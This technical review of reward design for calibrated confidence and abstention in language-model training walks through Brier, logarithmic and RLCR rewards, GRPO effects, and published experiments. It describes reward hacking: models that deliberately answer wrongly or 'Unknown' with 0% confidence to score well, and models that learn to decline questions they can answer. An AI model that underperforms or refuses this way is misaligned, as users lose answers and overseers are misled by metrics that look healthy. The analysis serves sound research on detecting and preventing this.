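| Training reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
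| Correctness only | −31.7 | −54.7 | −37.7 | −58.6 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | −18.3 | −22.9 | −33.3 | −39.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | −3.8 | −1.3 | −21.0 | −8.9 |
| Overconfidence-1 | −1.5 | −11.5 | −14.0 | −8.9 |
| Brier plus correctness | −2.4 | −6.1 | −15.2 | +6.0 |
| Underconfidence-1 | −1.9 | −7.8 | −14.0 | −9.3 |
| Underconfidence-4 | +4.2 | −5.7 | −16.3 | −1.8 |
| Brier-log hybrid | −0.5 | −4.6 | −17.7 | −1.9 |

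Most of the values are negative. Moving toward the underconfident end mainly reduced overconfidence and did not produce deep underconfidence. The largest positive value, 6 points, came from the Brier reward, which favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. The results for Qwen 3 trained on the harder mathematics set, DeepMath-103K, are hard to interpret because more than half of its outputs had invalid formatting under three of the rewards.

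The evidence is much stronger for the overconfident half of the spectrum than for the other half. Compared with rewarding correctness only, the Brier reward moved the bias toward underconfidence by 23 to 65 points in the four columns. The hybrid's effect compared with the Brier reward was inconsistent. It moved the bias toward underconfidence in all four tasks with Qwen 2.5, but only by 1.5 to 1.9 points, and toward overconfidence by 2.6 points in Qwen 3 and 7.9 points in Gemma 4.

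Even the large changes may not be due to the lean. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalizes any misreport, as the losses of 0.004 and 0.006 show. The models were very overconfident before reinforcement learning, with a bias of about −70 points for Qwen 2.5 on BigMath, so a weak penalty may have left much of that overconfidence in place. Testing the lean separately would require rules that lean in different directions but penalize errors equally overall.

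The models were clearly underconfident on easy questions. With the Brier reward, Gemma 4 answered 64.5% of the modified HotpotQA questions correctly when both relevant passages were present, but its average confidence was 47.0%. On the easiest third of BigMath, Qwen 2.5 was right 95.3% of the time with an average confidence of 86.1%. On the hardest third, it was overconfident, with 31.2% of its answers correct and an average confidence of 50.5%.

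A bias toward low numbers can't explain the BigMath result, because under Overconfidence-4, which favors high numbers, Qwen 2.5 was even more underconfident on the easy questions, by 15.3 points, and more overconfident on the hard ones, by 28.7 points. Its confidence varied too little with difficulty. So a model can be underconfident on the questions it knows best without any reward for modesty, and an average across all questions can hide this.

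### A training step that pushes the other way

The training algorithm can undo the effect of a carefully designed reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards drives stated probabilities toward 0 and 1, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model makes a group of predictions about it, half at 70% and half at 90%. If the event happens, the 90% predictions have Brier scores that are better by 0.08. If it doesn't, their scores are worse by 0.32. On average, the 90% predictions do worse by 0.04 (0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04), so the reward favors 70%.

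Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size, so a rare, large failure no longer counts for more than a frequent, small gain. Whichever half did better gets +1 and the other half gets −1. The 90% predictions now average 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training moves the model toward them.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated events with known probabilities, using a logarithmic reward. With standard GRPO, the model learned to report 99%, the highest number available, for every event with a probability above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, for every event below 50%. ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division by the standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE on held-out genes was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same. PPO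 and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't use this division, also gave well-calibrated predictions. The researchers didn't train a model with the Brier score, but they calculated its training signal and found a similar bias.

This effect could outweigh a humility bonus. In the example with predictions of 70% and 90%, a bonus with b at 0.2 gives the lower predictions an extra 0.04. That is less than the 0.08 they lose when the event happens, so the same half of the group still scores higher for each outcome, and the standardized rewards don't change. If every group were split between two nearby numbers, the stated probability would keep rising until it reached 1 − b/2, or 90%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the same bonus would lower it to 60%. Real groups contain more than two values, so the bonus would probably have some effect, but the example shows that we can't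 predict from the reward formula alone whether a model becomes underconfident.

Bereket and Leskovec use "overconfidence" to mean predictions that are too extreme in either direction. If the predictions were a model's confidence in its own answers, its confidence in answers with a 30% chance of being right would drift toward 0%, which is underconfidence. Their experiments don't quite cover that case, because all the predictions in a group were scored against the same outcome. When a model samples several different answers to a question, some may be right and others wrong, and the bias could be weaker. Tan and colleagues left out the division because of Bereket and Leskovec's finding, so their results show the effect of the rewards without it.

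## How a reward for modest or accurate confidence can make wrong answers pay

A model can make its confidence match its accuracy by changing the number it states or by changing how often it is right. Lowering accuracy is much easier than raising it. A model that gets 90% of certain chemistry questions right may be unable to reach 100%, but it can reach 0% by giving wrong answers. If it also states a confidence of 0%, it is perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The model gives wrong answers with low confidence because doing so earns the reward for matching confidence to outcome.

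The loophole is largest when the reward scores only confidence. As the tungsten example showed, an honest attempt with success probability p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has none. The only other way to have no expected penalty is to give an answer that is sure to be right, with 100% confidence.

Training only the confidence number, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoids the problem but can't improve the answers. A reward that trains both the answers and the confidence must also give credit for correct answers.

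### Paying for correctness as well as confidence

Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. With stated confidence q, a right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

Both parts of the paper's theorem follow from this formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, because the second term is then zero. When confidence is set this way, the expected reward is p², so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. In the tungsten example, answering "tungsten" with 90% confidence earns 0.81 on average, and answering "tantalum" with 0% confidence earns 0.

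The theorem depends on the Brier penalty having a limit. A right answer with 0% confidence loses 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing, so a reward of 1 for correctness is just enough to make up the difference. The logarithmic score has no such limit. At 1% confidence, a right answer loses 4.6 points and a wrong one loses 0.01. At 0.1%, the right answer loses 6.9. With any fixed reward for correctness, a right answer earns less than a wrong one when the confidence given for both is low enough. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to other proper scoring rules if the difference between the penalties for right and wrong answers is bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough to cover it.

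In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. The models trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some with relevant passages removed. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. On six other datasets that neither model had trained on, the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model, and its average accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9%.

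### When the confidence penalty is too heavy

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the Brier penalty and leave the reward for correctness at 1. Stating the true probability is still the best report. But an honest attempt now earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3 it is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, and a sure failure earns 0. The table compares this reward with three others, assuming honest confidence in each case.

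| True chance of being right | Brier score only | RLCR | Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0% (sure failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, failing pays better on any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right.

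The doubled penalty also makes the expected reward dip below zero, to a low of −0.125 at p = 0.25. A model with a 30% chance of success gains a little by improving to 35%, but would gain more by failing completely. A model with a 20% chance loses reward with each small improvement until it passes 25%, and its expected reward stays below zero until it reaches 50%. A model can always lower its success probability by giving nonsense on some of its attempts.

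### Accuracy under hackable rewards

Tan and colleagues trained models with all of these rewards. When they scored only confidence, using either the Brier or the logarithmic score, Qwen 2.5 (3B) ended with an accuracy of 0.01% or less on all four datasets. Qwen 3 (4B), which they trained on two of those datasets, ended with an accuracy between 0.06% and 1%.

The mixed rewards had less uniform effects. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 on the modified HotpotQA. The first three columns of numbers give accuracy by how many of the two relevant passages the model had, and the last two measure its confidence across all questions.

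| Training reward | Both passages | One passage | Neither passage | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.549 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.204 | 0.75 |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.119 | 0.89 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.042 | 0.97 |

Compared with training for correctness only, the doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by 16% when it had both passages and by 54% when it had neither. The formula predicts roughly this pattern, because failing earns a higher reward only on questions the model would probably get wrong. The logarithmic score, which makes failing earn a higher reward on more questions, reduced accuracy more at every level. The pattern was milder in Qwen 3, whose accuracy under the doubled penalty fell from 66.6% to 64.9%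 with both passages and from 21.3% to 13.8% with neither.

The Brier score and AUROC, in the last two columns, both improve from one row to the next, so a developer who looked only at these measures would miss the failure and choose the least accurate model. A model that fails on most questions can predict most of its results correctly by reporting low confidence. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average RLCR reward, is a better guide. It is 0.21 for RLCR, 0.17 for the doubled penalty and 0.05 for the logarithmic score.

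On DeepMath-103K, the harder of the two mathematics sets, Qwen 2.5 got 16.3% of the questions right before reinforcement learning and 42.4% after training for correctness only. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell to 0.02%, and with the logarithmic score it fell to almost zero. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The grader counts this as a wrong answer, so the reward is calculated as for an answer certain to be wrong. The response reads like an honest admission of ignorance, but with the doubled penalty it would also earn the highest reward on a question the model could get right 40% of the time.

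The same reward did little harm elsewhere. With the doubled penalty, Qwen 2.5's accuracy was 67.1% on BigMath and 65.1% on the original HotpotQA, within a point of correctness-only training on both. Qwen 3 didn't collapse on DeepMath either, and reached 69.1%. These results are mostly consistent with the 50% threshold, since the models could answer well over half of the questions correctly, so trying to do so earned more reward on average.

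The results on the hardest third of BigMath fit the formula less well. Accuracy there was 32.3% with correctness-only training and fell only to 31.9% with the doubled penalty, possibly because the average combines questions the model nearly always gets right with others it almost never does. The model earns more reward by trying on the questions it usually gets right, and failing on purpose changes little on the rest. A model may also notice a missing passage more easily than it can judge in advance that a mathematics problem is too hard. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking occurs, so the formula can identify which questions are at risk but can't predict whether the model will start failing them in a given training run.

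A model can learn to underperform in this way without a plan or a motive. If "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0 and honest attempts at the same question average −0.12, training will tend to make "Unknown" more common, whether or not the model represents the reward or the consequences of failing. The prompts told the models to maximize their scores but didn't give the formula, so the experiments can't rule out that a model reasoned about its reward. But the reward's effect on training is enough to explain the underperformance, so low accuracy with matching low confidence isn't by itself evidence of strategic modesty.

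### A humility bonus weakens the reward for effort

A bonus for low confidence can also reduce the reward for getting answers right. With the humility bonus from the previous section added to RLCR, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)² + b(1 − q).

The best report is still p − b/2, or 0 if p is below b/2. Putting that report into the formula gives the most the model can expect to earn:

b + (p − b/2)² when p is at least b/2, and b when p is lower.

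Without the bonus, the expected reward rises at a rate of 2p as p, the chance of being right, increases. With the bonus, the rate falls to 2p − b, because an answer that is more likely to be right calls for a higher confidence number, which reduces the bonus. When p is below b/2, the rate is zero, because the model reports 0% confidence and a right answer at 0% confidence gets the same reward as a wrong one.

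The table works this out for b = 0.4. It is an illustration based on the algebra, and doesn't describe any trained model.

| True chance of being right | Best report | Expected reward with the bonus | Gain over a sure failure, with the bonus | Gain over a sure failure, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
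| 10% | 0% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.01 |

With the bonus alone, an answer that is certain to be wrong never earns more than an honest attempt. But on hard questions, the gain from trying is small enough that a minor penalty could outweigh it. For example, a developer might also penalize long answers, so that working through a problem loses 0.02 more reward than writing "Unknown". Trying would then be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 14% without the bonus, or above 34% with it.

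The bonus does more harm when the confidence penalty is already too heavy. With the doubled Brier penalty, failing earns more reward than trying on any question where the model has less than a 50% chance of success. Adding a bonus with b = 0.4 raises that threshold to about 69%, so a model could gain reward by failing on questions it would usually get right.

### What makes a reward safe in theory

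Tan and colleagues give three conditions that a reward must meet to be non-hackable:

- The reward for a right answer rises with stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
- Stating the true probability earns the best expected reward.
- With honest confidence, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right.

They prove that a reward that meets the second condition also meets the first, so a developer needs to check only the second and third. When confidence is honest, the rate at which the expected reward rises with p equals the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong answer at that confidence. The third condition therefore requires that a right answer never receive a smaller reward than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence.

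In RLCR, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one given with the same confidence q, and this difference is never negative. With the doubled penalty, the difference is 4q − 1, which is negative below 25% confidence. At 10% confidence, for example, a right answer earns −0.62 and a wrong one earns −0.02. The humility bonus adds the same amount to both rewards, so the difference stays at 2q. But the bonus leads the model to report a lower q, which shrinks the difference and weakens the incentive to answer correctly. The model also no longer earns the most by stating its true probability of being right.

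Bets can also explain why RLCR passes. Suppose a bet with threshold t wins 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only when the chance of being right is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at a threshold of 90%. Stating a confidence of q is like taking every bet with a threshold below q, and RLCR's reward is the average result across all thresholds, with more weight on the low ones. An honest model takes only the bets that favor it, and more bets favor it as it improves. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward meeting at least a weak form of their conditions has this structure, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers, where the amount for right answers must be at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

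Even the logarithmic score is safe if its penalty is capped. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of about 0.19 and set a minimum confidence of about 0.5%, so a right answer always earned at least as much reward as a wrong one. With this capped score, Qwen 2.5 reached 43.3% accuracy on DeepMath, where the full-weight version had destroyed its accuracy.

### Safe rewards that still lost accuracy

Meeting these conditions guarantees that trying hard and reporting honestly earns the highest reward, but not that training will produce that behavior. The Brier-log hybrid, the reward at the underconfident end of the spectrum described in the previous section, meets all three conditions. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 26.4% with this hybrid, compared with 42.4% with a correctness-only reward and 40.6% with RLCR.

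This looks more like slow learning than hacking. The model improved on its starting accuracy of 16.3%, and the loss wasn't concentrated on the harder questions. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy was 38% lower on the easiest third and 30% lower on the hardest. The formula suggests a possible cause, though this is only an inference and the hybrid had no such effect on BigMath. When confidence is low, the hybrid gives about half as much reward as RLCR. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.02 with the hybrid, 0.04 with RLCR and 0.20 with correctness only. A model that starts with low accuracy therefore gets a very weak signal to improve. The hybrid also penalizes confident errors heavily, and the model's average confidence before reinforcement learning was about 93%, so it could gain much more reward by lowering its confidence than by finding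 better answers.

RLCR itself reduced accuracy much more in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of three models trained to answer questions with a search tool over a copy of Wikipedia. Compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. ECE also fell, from 0.528 to 0.091, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94, so answers got worse while calibration improved, as they did with the doubled penalty.

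The model's Brier score on these questions was also 0.091. The two measures are equal when every stated confidence is either 0% or 100%. If that happened here, the model must have stated 0% confidence on at least two-thirds of the questions, although the correctness-only version got 43% of them right. Xuan and colleagues interpret the loss of accuracy as reward hacking.

Their explanation is that RLCR leaves a "safe failure" loophole, because a right answer with 0% confidence gets the same reward as a wrong one. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the same point mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. In their Proposition 9, a right answer gets a reward of α, and the Brier penalty applies to every answer. The expected reward then rises with the chance of being right at a rate of α − 1 + 2q, where q is the stated confidence, held fixed. RLCR sets α to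 1, so the rate is 2q, which is zero when q is zero. A model that has started to report 0% on a question therefore gets no reward for an occasional right answer unless it raises its confidence in the same attempt.

RLCR can also push an overconfident model toward 0% confidence in the first place. Its expected reward is q(2p − q), which is negative when stated confidence, q, is more than twice the true chance of being right, p. With a 30% chance and 90% stated confidence, an attempt has an expected reward of −0.27, so failing with 0% confidence is an improvement because its reward is 0. Reporting an honest 30% would raise the expected reward to 0.09, but the model has to find that behavior during training. The theorem of Damani and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because its second part compares only answers with honest confidence.

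Before training, the search agent built on Qwen2.5-3B got 34.3% of Natural Questions right, and its average confidence was 90% on a set of questions it got wrong. If it was about as confident in its right answers, its attempts would have earned about −0.19 on average under RLCR. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues trained were also very overconfident at the start, yet they kept their accuracy under RLCR. Xuan and colleagues suggest that tools make the problem worse because search results are noisy and the agent can act in more ways.

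### Widening the margin for right answers

Che and colleagues propose fixing this by making α larger than 1. With α at 2, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one even at 0% confidence, so the model always gains by improving its chance of being right. The best confidence to report is still the true probability of being right.

Xuan and colleagues designed a similar fix, the margin-separated calibration reward. A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂q², where β₁ and β₂ weight the confidence terms. A right answer therefore always earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. They also tried RLCR with the Brier penalty cut to a third, which is equivalent to setting α to 3. The table gives accuracy and ECE on Natural Questions.

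| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1%, 0.528 | 61.1%, 0.363 | 45.7%, 0.452 |
| RLCR | 22.3%, 0.091 | 65.2%, 0.221 | 28.5%, 0.115 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier penalty | 44.5%, 0.307 | 67.7%, 0.281 | 44.2%, 0.274 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5%, 0.303 | 69.3%, 0.238 | 45.5%, 0.272 |

Both repairs restored the lost accuracy on this benchmark. Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy with the margin-separated reward was never more than 0.7 points below correctness-only training, and ECE was always lower. The smaller Brier penalty did slightly worse than the margin-separated reward on both measures in every case. However, the repairs lose some of RLCR's calibration. For Qwen2.5-3B, an ECE of 0.303 is much better than 0.528 but far from RLCR's 0.091, though the RLCR-trained model reached that figure partly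 by failing on questions it could have answered.

The two repairs have the same form when β₁ and β₂ are equal, because the margin-separated reward is then a Brier penalty with a larger reward for correctness, as Che and colleagues recommend. If β₂ is larger than β₁, the reward still favors effort, but the best report falls below the true probability, as with the unequal penalties in the previous section. A developer who wants honest confidence reports should therefore keep β₁ and β₂ equal.

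Che and colleagues tested their version with α at 2 on two Qwen2.5 models answering short factual questions. In the 1.5B model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and calibration also improved, with the Brier score falling from 0.27 to 0.22. But the confidence numbers came from a probe on the model's internal activations rather than from the model's own statements. These runs support the reward's general direction, but the comparison by Xuan and colleagues is better evidence about verbalized confidence because it varied the size of the Brier penalty and used numbers the models wrote themselves.

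A larger reward for correctness would also undo some of the harm from a humility bonus. With α at 2 and b at 0.4, the expected reward rises one-for-one with the chance of being right, even when that chance is below 20%. In that range, RLCR with the same bonus gives the model no reason to improve. But the model would still do best by reporting its confidence 20 points too low.

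## How credit for "I don't know" can silence a model that knows

In the experiments described so far, a model that wrote "Unknown" got the same reward as one that gave a wrong answer with the same confidence. A developer can instead reward abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. This gives the model a reason to admit ignorance, which most leading models have needed because they guess too often. But in some experiments, models rewarded this way learned to decline nearly every question, including questions they could answer correctly more than 90% of the time.

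### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on an exam because a blank scores no better than a wrong answer. Most benchmarks work the same way, so a model that guesses when it is unsure scores higher than one that knows just as much but says "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can favor models that guess even if no training reward does.

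Better models will still need to abstain sometimes, because some facts are too rare to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A model can still avoid giving a false answer by declining, so OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

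In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how abstaining affects a model's score. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for each of them.

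### The threshold for answering

The usual remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, take away L points for a wrong one, and give 0 for an abstention. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

on average. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. With L at 1, the threshold is 50%. With L at 4.5, it is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. With no penalty it is zero, and the model should always guess. The information theorist C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970.

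A developer can get the same threshold without penalizing wrong answers by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and L/(1 + L) for an abstention.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, which the model often can't know. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did this, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, where the thresholds are 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

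These results show that the models, all from 2025, were overconfident. They also suggest that using the same score as a training reward is risky. If a model can raise its average reward by declining every question, training may teach it to do that, even though it would get a higher reward by answering only the questions it knows.

### How the reward leads to silence

Che and colleagues prove that credit for "I don't know" can make a model abstain even when it knows the answer, and that the KL penalty, meant to keep a model close to its starting point, may not prevent this. Their analysis treats abstention as a separate action, so the model decides whether to answer before it writes anything.

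Suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. With L at 4.5, answering a hard question earns 5.5 × 0.25 − 4.5 = −3.125 on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.725. A model that answers everything therefore averages

0.8 × (−3.125) + 0.2 × 0.725 = −2.355.

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns 0.145. Abstaining on everything earns 0.

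Training pushes the model to answer easy questions more often and hard ones less often. Because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for every question, making it less likely to answer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones, unless it has already learned to tell them apart. In this example, the hard questions push the shared tendency to answer down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up (2.5 against 0.145).

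The model could recover later by learning to separate the two kinds of question, but by then it gets little feedback. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the internal score that determines it, with a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). As v rises, the average reward from a question changes at the rate

a(1 − a)((1 + L)p − L).

When a is near zero, so is this rate, because a model that rarely answers is rarely rewarded for a correct answer. The KL penalty pulls the score toward its starting value v₀ with strength βa(1 − a)(v₀ − v), where β is the penalty coefficient. This pull also fades as a approaches zero, because it contains the same factor, a(1 − a). The table shows both forces for an easy question, with β at 0.01 and a model that initially answered 88% of the time.

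| Probability of answering | Push toward answering from the reward | Pull toward answering from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | 0.0072 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.000072 | 0.000011 |

The KL penalty also does little to discourage silence. The model starts by answering 88% of the time on both kinds of question, so abstaining on everything has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, per question. With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points of reward. The model's average reward starts at 0.88 × (−2.355), or about −2.07, and abstaining on everything raises it by about 2.07 before the penalty.

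A developer watching the average reward would see it rise from about −2.07 toward 0, which is 93% of the way to the best possible value. The model has stopped answering, but the rise looks like successful training. Only a measure of coverage, the share of questions the model answers, would reveal the problem.

The training algorithm can also distort the penalty for wrong answers. GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of sampled answers. If seven of eight samples abstain and one answers, a wrong answer's reward of −4.5 becomes −2.65, and a right answer's reward of 1 becomes +2.65. The penalty then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 82% to 50%. So when a model rarely answers, GRPO pushes it to answer questions it has a 70% chance of getting right, although the reward was meant to discourage this. When answers are more common, the full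 penalty pushes the model to abstain. Che and colleagues predict that on such questions the model will settle at roughly one answer per group, so the group size would determine how often it answers.

### A model that stopped answering questions it knew

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with L at 4.5. As in the example, 80% of the questions were hard for the model (15% to 35% right) and 20% were easy (at least 90% right). The model's first token had to signal either answering or declining, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion can't explain the results.

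The researchers then tested the model on 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. But the model had kept its knowledge. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of the questions right on average. They sampled 256 forced answers per question, and in each run, accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the 82% threshold throughout, even allowing for sampling error.

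A control experiment traced the cause to the reward signal from the hard questions. The researchers repeated each run without that signal but kept the KL penalty on the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of test questions was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

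A single run with Qwen2.5-7B collapsed too, but later recovered. This model was more cautious to begin with. When offered the option to decline, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its median probability of answering the easy questions fell sharply by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It rose again between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0. The mean ended at only 0.65, so the model was still declining many questions it knew. In the control run, the median reached 0.93 by step 10 and then 1.0.

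The theory allows this kind of escape, because training still pushes the model slightly toward answering as long as its probability of answering isn't exactly zero. But the escape can take an extremely long time, and a developer who stopped training at step 5,000 would have had a nearly silent model.

### When the collapse should not occur

The collapse requires three conditions in the cases Che and colleagues analyze:

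- Answering every training question loses points on average.
- The questions share the decision to answer, and the model's internal sense of its own knowledge can shift that decision only within limits.
- Abstention is an action the model can take during training.

The first condition depends on both the penalty and the questions. In the example above, average accuracy is 39%, below the 82% threshold. In one of their simulations, where average accuracy was 55%, a penalty of 4.5 caused a collapse but a penalty of 1 didn't.

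This may explain why other researchers have successfully trained models to abstain. TruthRL (2025) and TIAR (2026) both reward abstention as an action, and both reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. According to Che and colleagues, both set L to 1, so answering everything loses points only if average accuracy is below 50%. They think accuracy was plausibly higher, because the training questions were hand-picked or came with retrieved documents. GRPO's distortion also does no harm at this setting, since the penalty is already 1. The explanation fits the published settings, but Che and colleagues didn't test it by rerunning either method.

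Che and colleagues chose their training questions to meet the first condition, and both of their models come from the same family. They also gave the model a fixed point at which to decline. A deployed model can decline in many phrases, or halfway through an answer, and they have not tested whether the collapse occurs in those cases. Their experiments therefore show that this reward can cause the collapse, but not that it has happened in released models.

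### Training a confidence number and abstaining later

Their fix removes the third condition. During training, the model must answer every question and report a confidence. The reward combines correctness with a Brier term, with more weight on correctness. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. Because the model always answers, it keeps getting feedback on questions it has become unsure about. The developer can also use different thresholds for trivia and medical questions without retraining.

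In the 1.5B model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy and calibration also improved. In the single 7B run, coverage reached 98%. The 1.5B model still withheld about a fifth of the answers that were very likely to be right, because the probe's confidence estimates were too low for many of them. Some underconfidence remains after this fix, but it no longer stops the model from learning.

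The scoring rule has to distinguish between confidence values across the whole range. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave all values below the threshold the same score, since the model would abstain on those questions anyway. The score then gave no incentive to correct confidence that was too low, and the model never did better than with the full Brier score.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also kept the decision to abstain out of the language model's training. They trained a probe to estimate, at each point in the model's reasoning, the chance that the final answer would be right, and stopped the model when the estimate fell below a threshold. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 normally got 43% right. When the threshold was high enough to stop 90% of attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the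 best alternative method.

That setting is very cautious. Out of 100 problems, the model completes 10 and gets about 9 right, when it could have got 43 right by attempting them all. But the loss is visible, and the developer can reverse it just by lowering the threshold.

### Adjusting the credit during training

Another approach keeps abstention as an action but varies its reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and an abstention earned an amount they varied. They began reinforcement learning either from the ordinary model or after first training it on 5,000 examples of successful searching from a stronger model (a "warm" start in the table below). The results are averages over three benchmarks.

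| Start and credit for abstaining | Right answers | Abstentions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, none | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adaptive | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Warm, none | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Warm, fixed at 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Warm, adaptive | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

In the second row, the model declined nearly every question, although a credit of 0.05 should lead it to abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. The same model learned to answer about half of the questions when abstaining earned nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lazy refusal", since declining takes one short output while a search takes many steps. GRPO's standardization probably adds to the problem. If four samples in a group abstain and four are wrong, the abstentions get +1 and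 the wrong answers get −1, whether the credit is 0.05 or 0.5. A model that is still bad at searching will produce many groups like this.

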